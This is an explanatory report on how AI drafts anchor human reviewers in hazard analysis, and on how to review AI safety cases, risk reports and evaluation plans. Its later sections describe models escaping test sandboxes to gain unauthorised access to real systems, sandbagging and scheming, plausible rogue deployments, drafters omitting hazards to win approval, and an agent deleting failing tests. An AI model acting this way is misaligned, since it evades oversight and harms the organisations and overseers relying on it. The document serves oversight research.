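Several AI models share the problem of leaning toward an expert's answers once they see them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases. Each model analysed the case alone, then again with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps. The second time, it was also told to do its own analysis. The share of runs with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

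Giving the models an expert's list raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some models may simply have copied the diagnosis, since it was on the expert's list. An overseer gains nothing from an AI that repeats hazards the overseer has already written down, and the repetition may do harm if it looks like independent confirmation.

Lopez and colleagues also gave the models lists that left out the correct diagnosis, to see what happens when the person is wrong. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. A reviewer could pass a blind spot on to an AI in a similar way. Suppose a reviewer of a coding agent lists only outside attackers, then gives that list to an AI and asks what is missing. The AI may add more outside attackers and fail to mention that the agent could delete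 a failing test, a hazard it might have listed if it hadn't seen the reviewer's list.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. After seeing a misleading list, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no meaningful drop. Newer models have replaced both and may well be less affected. But a model can do well on average and still repeat particular misleading entries. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 lost little diagnostic accuracy but repeated 25.9% of the misleading next steps that could have killed a patient.

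When Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, those models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists. The researchers also ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter suits a treatment plan, where an unusual recommendation may be dangerous, but it would be a bad way to compile a first list of hazards, because a hazard that appears in just one run of 20 may be the one nobody else has considered.

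### Keeping the lists separate

The simplest way to prevent an AI from repeating the reviewer's list is not to show it the list. The reviewer can write a list while the AI analyses the same system in a separate session. Neither sees the other's work until both have finished, so the lists can't influence each other while they are being written. This takes no more of the reviewer's time than having the reviewer write a list first.

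None of these experiments merged separate lists and counted what the merged list contained. Everett's trial offers a hint of what merging could add. The researchers compared 29 doctors' lists with analyses by an AI that hadn't seen them. In 28 cases, the doctor's list contained at least one diagnosis missing from the AI's analysis, although the AI offered five diagnoses and each doctor only three. When the AI had seen the doctor's list, it covered everything on the list in about half of the cases. This is evidence only of variety, because some of the doctors' extra diagnoses may have been wrong.

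Merging the lists can bring back the AI's influence. A person who merges a fluent AI draft with a colleague's rough notes may keep the draft's headings and drop any note that doesn't fit under them. If an AI does the merging, it may reword unusual entries until they resemble the common ones, much as GPT-4.1 made people's car-part ideas more alike. Either way, the reviewer who wrote the original list should check that every hazard on it is in the merged list or was removed for a stated reason.

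## Can the cost of each order of work be calculated and measured?

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives formulas for the share of hazards that a safety team would find under different orders of work. By these formulas, an engineer who reads the AI's draft first ends up with fewer hazards on the list than one who has no AI at all. But Siddique assumed the numbers in the formulas, and some of the comparisons don't treat the orders of work equally. When they are compared on equal terms, separate lists still find the most hazards, but reading the draft first can find more than working alone if it weakens the engineer's search less than Siddique assumes. An experiment with about 250 people could measure how much reading the draft weakens the search.

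### Four mechanisms and four formulas

Siddique's running example is a humanoid robot that looks after elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics literature might list mechanical failures and collisions but miss the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot. Siddique describes four mechanisms that would make an engineer reading this list less likely to add the missing hazard, and gives each a number.

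| Mechanism | What Siddique assumes | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: the engineer thinks in the AI's categories | 80% of possible hazards remain within reach | 0.8 |
| Attention: checking the draft replaces searching | 30% of the effort goes on searching | 0.3 |
| Confidence: the engineer doubts hazards that the AI didn't list | The engineer keeps 70% of them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure: managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast | 60% of the usual time remains | 0.6 |

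Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering and that they only illustrate a moderate effect. The factors for framing, attention and confidence multiply to 0.168, so the engineer keeps about a sixth of their usual ability to find what the AI missed. Time pressure reduces that ability further.

Suppose an engineer working alone with enough time finds 85% of all hazards, and the AI's draft contains 65%. The share on the final list is then:

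0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The draft lists 65% of the hazards. The engineer finds about 9% of the remaining 35%, which adds about 3 percentage points. The total is 68%, 17 points below the 85% that the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique gives a formula for each of four arrangements. Below, *h* is the share of hazards one person finds alone, *a* is the share in the AI's draft, and *k* is the number of reviewers.

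| Arrangement | Formula with Siddique's values | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft first | a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − 0.168 × 0.6 × h)^k] | 0.68 (one reviewer) |
| Separate lists | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a) | 0.88 (three reviewers) |
| Own list first | h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × a | 0.90 (one reviewer) |
| AI does only the paperwork | h × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 0.84 (one reviewer) |

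The formula for separate lists removes 12% of the hazards (0.3 × 0.4) as blind spots that the people and the AI share. When the engineer writes a list first, the formula multiplies by 0.7 twice, once for the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts and once for the share of its ability that the AI keeps after seeing the engineer's list. In the paperwork arrangement, the AI only formats the analysis and checks it against standards, so it can't add hazards. There is a small risk that the AI ends up doing some of the real analysis by mistake.

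### Checking the calculations

If a draft is good enough, it can make up for the weaker search. Siddique says that draft first matches a person working alone once the draft contains 74% of the hazards. The paper's own formula gives about 84%:

0.85 × (1 − 0.168 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.836

With a draft that contains 74%, the final list would have only 76% of the hazards, well short of 85%.

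The published comparison between draft first (0.68) and separate lists (0.88) also uses one reviewer for draft first and three for separate lists. With three reviewers, draft first gives about 0.73. With one reviewer, separate lists give about 0.84. Using the same number of reviewers for both reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to about 15 or 16, which is still large.

Siddique also reports that separate lists do 3 points better than a person alone, but almost all of that gain comes from the two extra people. By the same formula, three people without AI would find 87.8% of the hazards, and adding the AI's list would raise this to 87.9%.

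Only the formula for separate lists subtracts shared blind spots. Applying the same subtraction to one person working without AI would lower the share of hazards that person finds from 85% to 77.5%. The subtraction also produces an impossible result when the AI is very good. If the AI's list has 95% of the hazards, merging it with one engineer's list gives 87%, but a merged list can't be shorter than either of its parts unless somebody deletes entries. Without the subtraction, one reviewer and an AI whose list has 65% of the hazards find 95% between them.

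Siddique also treats time pressure unevenly, saying that it applies when engineers write their own list first but leaving it out of the formula. For separate lists, Siddique suggests that engineers would keep about 85% of their usual time, because managers can more easily see why the work needs it. If the same holds for own list first, the result for that order drops from 0.90 to 0.81. If engineers keep only 60%, as Siddique assumes for draft first, it drops to 0.67.

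The next table compares the orders of work on the same assumptions, with one reviewer, the same time pressure and nothing subtracted for shared blind spots in every row.

| Time available | Person alone | Draft first | Own list first | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 85% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The published loss of 17 points is the difference between a hurried engineer with a draft and an unhurried one without. If both are equally hurried, the draft helps: the result is 0.68 with it and 0.51 without.

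The bottom row probably underrates searching alone first. Siddique's formulas assume that 60% of the time yields 60% of the discoveries, but people usually find the easy hazards early. If each hour instead uncovers the same fraction of the remaining hazards, an engineer who finds 85% in the full time would find 68% in 60% of it. Applying the same assumption to the time lost to checking gives 0.78 for own list first and 0.71 for draft first, so own list first is ahead again.

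Siddique suggests using the formula to set a minimum time for the work, below which an engineer who sees the draft first would do worse than one working alone. With Siddique's own numbers, the engineer who sees the draft first does worse even without time pressure, and would need four times the usual hours to do as well. An organisation in that position should change the order of work, since a longer schedule is unlikely to be enough.

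### How strong is the effect really?

Separate lists do better in every row of the table, but the formulas guarantee this because each mechanism multiplies the engineer's ability by a number below 1. A draft can therefore only weaken the search in these calculations, while in practice it might also help engineers think of other hazards. In one part of Spadini's experiment, developers who saw a comment were about 1.4 times as likely to find the bugs it didn't mention, whereas Siddique's factor is 0.168.

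The formula for separate lists also assumes that whoever merges them keeps every real hazard. If that person wrongly rejected 30% of the hazards that only the AI had found, the full-time result would fall from 0.95 to 0.92.

Other experiments suggest that 0.168 is too pessimistic. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers who started from GPT-4's review kept about 28% of their ability to find the faults it had missed, or more if those faults were unusually hard. Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram readers kept 46% of their ability to find cancers the software left unmarked, and 80% for cancers where it marked only the wrong place. Taplin's radiologists also kept about 80%.

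Within this range, seeing the draft first can help or harm. With Siddique's other numbers and no time pressure, an engineer who sees the draft first does as well as one working alone if they keep about 67% of their ability to find the hazards it omits. At 28%, the final list contains 73% of all hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone. At 80%, it contains 89%, slightly more than the engineer would find alone and nearly as many as if they had written their own list first. Siddique writes that the qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but the claim that seeing the draft first is worse than using no AI fails at 80%, a value observed in radiologists.

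The claim also depends on the person finding more hazards than the AI. If the draft contains more hazards than the person would find alone, and the person doesn't delete real ones, starting from the draft can't produce a shorter list than working alone. It can still produce a shorter list than having the person and the AI work separately and combining their lists.

Better drafts help draft first most, as the following results for one reviewer with no time pressure show. They use Siddique's factor of 0.168.

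| Share of hazards in the AI's draft | Draft first | Own list first | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Showing engineers the draft first works better than having them write their own list first once the draft contains about 90% of the hazards. If engineers who write their own list first lose 15% of their time and those who see the draft first lose 40%, the draft needs to contain only about 82% of the hazards.

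The reason is that Siddique assumes people keep every real hazard in a draft they read first but accept only 70% of the AI's suggestions once they have a list of their own. Fogliato's radiologists give this difference some support, since they rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's, but Everett's doctors were much more willing to. If engineers accepted every sound suggestion, and the AI hadn't seen their list, the formula for writing their own list first would be the same as the one for separate lists. An organisation can therefore get the benefit of an excellent draft without showing it to people first, by making sure they consider the AI's entries properly.

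These formulas all count hazards equally. A list with 95% of the hazards could still leave out the one that would kill somebody, so a small difference between two results near the bottom of the last table could matter more than a large difference near the top.

### An experiment that would measure it

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement, while researchers record how the engineers divide their effort, what they keep and what they find independently. Such a study needs a system whose hazards the researchers know but the participants don't.

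A finished project would be a good source, because some of its hazards will have been found only in testing or use. Hazards that researchers invent may be too easy. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites an argument by Musa and colleagues that people find planted software defects much more easily than natural ones. Briand and colleagues therefore used requirements documents containing their writers' accidental defects.

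Suppose the system has 20 known hazards. An AI writes a draft, and the researchers edit it into two versions, each listing the 10 hazards that the other omits. Each hazard is then missing for some participants and present for others. The researchers can compare how often people find a hazard when their draft omits it with how often people find it without a draft. The published results of the GPT-4 experiment don't allow this comparison.

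Researchers would remove hazards from the draft at random, but a real AI probably omits some kinds more than others. A follow-up with an unedited draft would show whether people also miss more of the hazards that the AI overlooks by itself.

The researchers would assign participants at random to four groups, each with two hours in total.

| Group | How the two hours are spent |
|---|---|
| No draft | 120 minutes of searching |
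| Draft first | 120 minutes with the draft |
| Own list first | 60 minutes of searching, then 60 minutes with the draft |
| Separate lists | 100 minutes of searching, then 20 minutes to merge the list with the draft |

Unless the total time is fixed, a longer list of hazards could simply come from more work, since people who write their own ideas first tend to take longer. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on repairing security flaws in code, is a useful precedent. Participants had at most 30 minutes for each task. They did two tasks by hand and two with a language model, and could search the web in both conditions. Each task was done both ways across the group. Participants also had two practice tasks, which would help here because people may not have used the hazard-listing form before.

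The researchers could also themselves combine each list from the no-draft group with the draft, to show what perfect merging would achieve. If the separate-lists group did worse than these combined lists, the reason would be the hazards people dropped while merging, the 20 minutes they spent on it, or both.

The main outcome is the share of omitted hazards that each person finds. The length of the final lists and the overlap between them are further outcomes. An assistant would remove the draft's entries, put the remaining hazards in the same format and shuffle them, so that the scorers can't tell which group an entry came from. Valid hazards that weren't on the researchers' list would go to a panel of experts who also don't know the group.

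Two people should score everything. In the GPT-4 experiment, two researchers scored all 72 reviews and disagreed about only three, but hazards are harder to match than planted faults. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two defence contractors. One had written "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". These look the same, but the second could also mean that the enemy might hear the equipment. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other listed only "human error". The scorers would need a rule, written in advance, for whether an entry as vague as "human error" counts as finding all three hazards, one or none.

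Recording participants' screens would show how much time they spend on the draft's entries. Asking them to note hazards they considered but rejected would show how often they defer to the AI, though being asked might make them reject fewer. Researchers could then replace Siddique's assumed factors for attention and confidence with measured ones.

### How many people it needs

The necessary number of people depends on the size of the effect and on how much reviewers differ from one another. Suppose the aim is to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of omitted hazards found, for example 30% instead of 40%. Suppose also that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which means that about two-thirds of people score within 20 points of their group's average. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), with a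 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number per group is then:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Four groups would need about 252 people and roughly 500 hours of their time. Comparing each of the three AI groups with the no-draft group requires three tests, and each could produce a false alarm by chance. A standard correction for this raises the number of people needed to about 84 per group, or 336 in total.

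With 24 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is 16 points here. A study the size of the GPT-4 experiment could therefore easily miss a loss of 10 points, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that there was no loss.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, similarly estimates that detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations (8 points here) takes just over 50 people if everyone works under both conditions. Studies that compare separate groups need 100, 200 or more. A study of AI-drafted threat models would therefore need far fewer engineers if each analysed one system with the draft first and another with their own list first. But they may carry habits from one task to the next, as Farsight users did.

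A cheaper way to improve precision is to use a system with more hazards. When a draft omits only 10 hazards, someone with a 40% chance of finding each one will often find 3 or 5 instead of 4 by luck, which accounts for over half of the variation in the example above. With 20 omitted hazards, the standard deviation falls to about 17 points and each group needs about 45 people instead of 63.

Finding 250 safety engineers would be hard but probably possible, since Bierstaker and colleagues recruited 395 experienced auditors. Far fewer people review safety cases for frontier AI, so researchers would probably have to test engineers from related fields and assume that the results carry over.

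### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Outside an experiment, the overlap between two lists gives a clue to how many hazards a system has. Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, they infer that they marked about half of the population. The method is called capture-recapture, and for hazards the formula is:

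estimated total = hazards on list A × hazards on list B ÷ hazards on both

Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one list has 20 hazards, another has 30, and 15 hazards are on both. The estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40. The two lists contain 35 different hazards, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

They then applied it to the two contractors, who were competing to supply the same equipment for a military vehicle. Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic design, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 67.5. Together the contractors had found 56, so about 11 or 12 were missing. By this estimate, one contractor had found 67% of the hazards and the other 49%. At the end, the contractors had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. Together they had found 46 of an estimated 46.9, and each had found between 85%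 and 87.5%.

That final range matches the 85% that Siddique assumes for a person working alone, but it describes professional teams at the end of a long project, so the halfway figures may be a better guide to what one reviewer finds in a few days.

The method assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second list. This is rarely quite true, because some hazards are obvious and almost everyone lists them. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Caseley and colleagues point out that if one team lists 30 hazards and a careless second team lists only the 20 easiest of them, the formula gives a total of 30, which would mean the first team had found everything.

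Briand and colleagues tested how much this matters with software professionals at NASA and eight documents whose defects were known. The estimates were usually too low. With two or three inspectors, no version of the method they tried was accurate enough, and with three, even the best was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, versions that allow for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. An estimate from one person's list and one AI's list is therefore very rough.

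A shared draft makes the problem much worse. In the invented system with 20 hazards, the reviewer found 9 alone, the draft listed 10, and 5 were on both lists. The formula gives 9 × 10 ÷ 5 = 18, which is fairly close to 20. Now suppose two reviewers both read the draft first, keep its 10 entries and each add 2 hazards that the other misses. They have 12 hazards each and 10 in common, so the estimate is 12 × 12 ÷ 10 = 14.4. Together they have listed 14, so they seem to have found nearly everything, but 6 hazards are missing. If they had both added the same 2, the estimate would be 12 and nothing would seem to be missing.

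Public health researchers have the same problem when they estimate the number of infections from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, notes that hospital doctors often supply the information for several of the databases. Cases in one database are then more likely to appear in another, which makes the estimate too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether two are independent. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) proposes a version of capture–recapture that allows for correlation between inspectors, and it did better than the standard methods in a numerical analysis.

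Comparing only what the reviewers added to the draft doesn't solve the problem. With two additions each, there may be no overlap, and the formula then divides by zero. If the draft has led both reviewers to the same additions, the estimate will again be too low. Lists that people wrote before they saw the draft are much better, provided that someone keeps the original versions.

Newer methods estimate the chance of meeting an undiscovered problem, not how many remain. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of user encounters in the sample. If testers examine 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and see 6 types of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new type is 6 ÷ 3,000, or 0.2%. In simulations with known defects, the average estimate was never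 below the true average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a limit that stays valid even if testers check it repeatedly and stop whenever they like. Its test uses 1,000 random samples of 3,000 sessions, each drawn from a collection of 4,961.

These methods suit failures that turn up in ordinary use, and they need a random sample of that use. They are much less helpful for rare catastrophes, because a hazard that occurs once in ten million sessions adds almost nothing to the chance of seeing something new in the next session, however many people it could harm.

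## How should people review AI-drafted safety cases, risk analyses and evaluation plans?

Before opening an AI-drafted safety case, a reviewer should write down what would have to be true for the system to be safe. For a risk analysis, they should write down where the system runs and who can access it, and for an evaluation plan, which results would change the decision. The AI can do work that the reviewer can check quickly, such as matching each claim to its evidence.

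This advice comes from experiments on other tasks and from a few real reviews of AI companies' documents. None of those documents is known to be AI-drafted, so the reviews show where gaps occur but not whether AI drafting makes the gaps harder to see.

### The premises of a safety case

A safety case can have sound logic and good test results but depend on a premise nobody has checked. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. DeepMind argues that a scheming AI could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini doesn't have both. If the first claim is wrong, even perfect tests of the second wouldn't show that the model is safe.

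*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders who spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They challenged its first step with real accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks, with no stealth.

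CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample to DeepMind's supporting claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that it meant only deliberate harm, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case was meant to cover mistakes, and a misaligned AI might also need only one bad change to cause a similar failure.

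Some key terms were also unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and it was unclear whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. An AI can use terms like these consistently throughout a fifty-page draft, so a reviewer who reads the draft first may never ask what they cover.

Before opening a safety case, a reviewer should write down what decision it is meant to support, how much harm would be too much, and who will use the system with which tools. The reviewer should then sketch a few ways the system could cause harm and list what would have to be true to prevent each one. For the coding agent in the earlier example, one item might be "programmers read every change before approving it". If the draft then says that a programmer approves every change, the reviewer is more likely to notice that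 the programmer could approve a change without reading it.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar order. They advise reviewers to analyse the routes to harm themselves, and ideally to judge the remaining risk and the weakest parts of the argument before seeing the developer's answers. But they had all read DeepMind's case before the team brainstormed routes to harm, so they didn't test this advice. They still found serious gaps, perhaps because they had about four person-months and set out to show that the system was unsafe. No second team worked in the recommended order for comparison, so we don't know what they missed.

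A list written beforehand also provides a fairer test of the company's safeguards. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. That claim depends partly on a list of eight pathways to harm. thezvi objects that dealing with eight known pathways shows little about unexpected ones, unless the company built its safeguards without those eight in mind. The company is less likely to have built its safeguards around hazards that a reviewer thinks of independently.

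The AI can list every claim with its evidence, find undefined terms and check that the cited works exist. A person needs to judge whether those works support the argument. For example, DeepMind cited two sources for the claim that a misaligned AI needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers concluded that the sources showed only that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

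### Places that a risk analysis leaves out

Anthropic's first general risk report, published in February 2026, had a gap of this kind. The company says in its August report, as quoted by The Next Web, that it had not considered its human feedback platforms "as a risk surface", meaning a place where harm could arise. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the platforms ran without the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

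A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of flagged exchanges, so the normal review process could not have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came neither from Anthropic's own teams nor from deliberate safety testing, plus 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said other similar problems were now more likely to exist.

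METR's review of the February report covered only the section on automated research and development, and the missing filters belonged under chemical and biological weapons, so this was not necessarily a failure of outside review.

The missing item was a place where people used the model, so more detail about how someone might build a weapon would not have revealed this gap. A reviewer should therefore start by listing every place the model runs, everyone who can reach it there, and the safeguards that apply. This information should come from engineers or access records, since an AI's draft might leave out the same place.

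Reviewers can use STPA, a hazard-analysis method that starts from losses and unsafe commands, to do this systematically. Its central diagram, the control structure, shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain a model of the environment in which the AI will operate, such as a control structure.

On such a diagram for a chatbot, the filter would be a controller that can block an answer. The analyst would ask what happens if it fails to block a harmful answer, blocks a harmless one, acts too late or stops too soon, and how anyone would know. If the diagram included the contractor platforms, the analyst would find the missing filters by asking about a failure to block, and the missing logs by asking how anyone would know. STPA would also miss the problem if the diagram left out those platforms. This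 example relies on hindsight, and the review of DeepMind's case did not test whether STPA finds more hazards in frontier AI than other methods.

Once people have agreed on the diagram, an AI can work through the many combinations of controller and failure. It can also search far more records than people could read, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. It is less clear that an AI can identify what is missing from the diagram. According to a passage from the August report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's monitoring could be turned off in simple ways and had gaps that a sufficiently aware AI could predict. When Anthropic asked several models to guess the most important weaknesses, the models didn't mention these. They may not have known about these weaknesses or may have kept quiet about them, but either way their list would have misled a reviewer who relied on it.

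### An AI that reviews the draft

Anthropic also asked Claude to review a draft of the August report. An instance of Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web doesn't say who wrote the draft, but if people did, the usual roles were reversed, with AI reviewing human work.

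Claude called the draft largely faithful but made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment.

Comparing a report with a company's records seems a good use of an AI, because the work is slow for people, who can then check each criticism against the records. But this comparison can't reveal a hazard that nobody has recorded. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also places Claude's review in the section on misalignment, so the review doesn't show whether Claude would have noticed the contractor platforms.

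Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it published the report without doing so. An organisation that wants to act on the AI's review should schedule it while there is still time to change the document.

### What an evaluation plan never tests

An evaluation plan can test every behaviour it lists well and still be used to support too broad a conclusion. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. DeepMind also hadn't shown that Gemini wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test). An AI drafting the plan could add fifty more tasks of the same type without solving either problem.

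An evaluation plan can also overlook risks in the test environment. For example, a plan for measuring hacking skill can easily assume that the model can't reach any real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own past cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which Claude reached the internet from or through an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

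The first search also missed some transcripts because the people who chose what to include had left them out. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. No human team could have read that many, but people had to decide which transcripts to include.

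Before opening an evaluation plan, a reviewer should write down, for each of the most serious hazards on their own list, what test result would stop or delay the system's release. They should also note how a test could give a reassuring result when the danger is real, for example because the model recognises the test. For the coding agent, one test might be to give it a failing check and see whether it deletes the check. Another might be to send programmers harmful changes and count how many they approve. An AI drafting a plan to evaluate a model could easily omit the second test, because that test evaluates the programmers.

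The AI can write variations of an agreed test, write the code to run it and count the results. A person should still read a random sample of complete transcripts, including ones the AI has marked as uninteresting.

### Reviewing a report or investigating the company

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with different levels of access. For the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic showed METR all the text it withheld from the public and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also saw an unredacted version of the February 2026 sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied further non-public material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that this section of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

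METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. A reviewer with only the public version would not have had those examples, even if they had carefully written their own list first.

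METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic thought they had not. Readers cannot easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

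All of these reviews except the last began with a company's report. The last, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), began with METR's own question of whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to information about how staff used and monitored them. METR ran its own tests and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

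This approach avoids starting from a company's list of hazards, but METR still chose a narrow question. An investigation of rogue agents probably wouldn't reveal contractors using a model without weapons filters. The companies also had some control over the evidence. They could redact non-public information or withdraw without public notice, though they couldn't veto the final report. METR acknowledges sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

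These reviews suggest that an overseer should ask for the complete draft, including anything withheld from the public. They also suggest asking for direct access to the system and its records, because a reviewer who sees only the evidence the drafter selected can find faults in the argument but may not learn what evidence is missing.

### A drafter with an interest in the verdict

The calculations in the previous section mostly treat a draft's omissions as accidental, but the omissions may be deliberate or learned if the drafter benefits from approval. For example, a company may want to release a product, or an AI may be assessing itself or a later version of itself. If training rewards an AI for drafts that reviewers approve, the AI may learn to leave out whatever makes reviewers hesitate, even without any intention to deceive.

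Omissions of this kind can make a draft look more complete than an honest one. In the invented system with 20 hazards, the reviewer's 9 and the draft's 10 had 5 in common, which gave a capture-recapture estimate of 18 hazards in total. If the drafter had mostly left out hazards that reviewers rarely think of, 8 of the reviewer's 9 might also be in the draft. The estimate would then drop to 9 × 10 ÷ 8 = 11.25. The two lists together would contain 11 hazards, so the search would look almost finished with 9 hazards missing.

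Writing a list first helps less against such a drafter, because the drafter can include everything on an obvious list. It may help to keep the reviewer's questions secret until the draft is finished and to let the reviewer choose which records to inspect. Another person could also argue against the draft. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify using the system. In one, they argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight, which can fail through time pressure, alert fatigue and automation bias.

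A second AI may not be an independent enough critic if it shares the first one's training or blind spots. It also isn't enough for the drafter to disclose a conflict of interest. Claude began its review of Anthropic's report by noting that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. The disclosure was useful, but readers still couldn't tell whether the conflict had affected what Claude left out.

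Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests companies report. A reviewer should therefore ask for some tests that neither the drafter nor the people who trained the model have seen.

### A schedule for an eight-hour review

The schedule below is for one person reviewing an AI-drafted safety case, risk analysis and evaluation plan for the coding agent. "Tested" means an experiment compared people who took a similar step with people who didn't, though in a different kind of task. "Inferred" means related evidence supports the step, and "untested" means it rests on judgement or on reviewers' advice. Nobody has tested the schedule as a whole.

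| Minutes | What the reviewer does | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reads a description of the system by its engineers and writes down the decision to be made and how much harm is too much | Untested | Advice from the DeepMind review |
| 45 | Draws who and what controls the agent, where it runs and who can reach it | Inferred | Auditors with a flowchart and a blank form found the most missing controls |
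| 75 | Lists hazards, first freely and then with a standard set of categories | Tested | People who wrote ideas first repeated less of the AI's output, but with no clear gain in variety |
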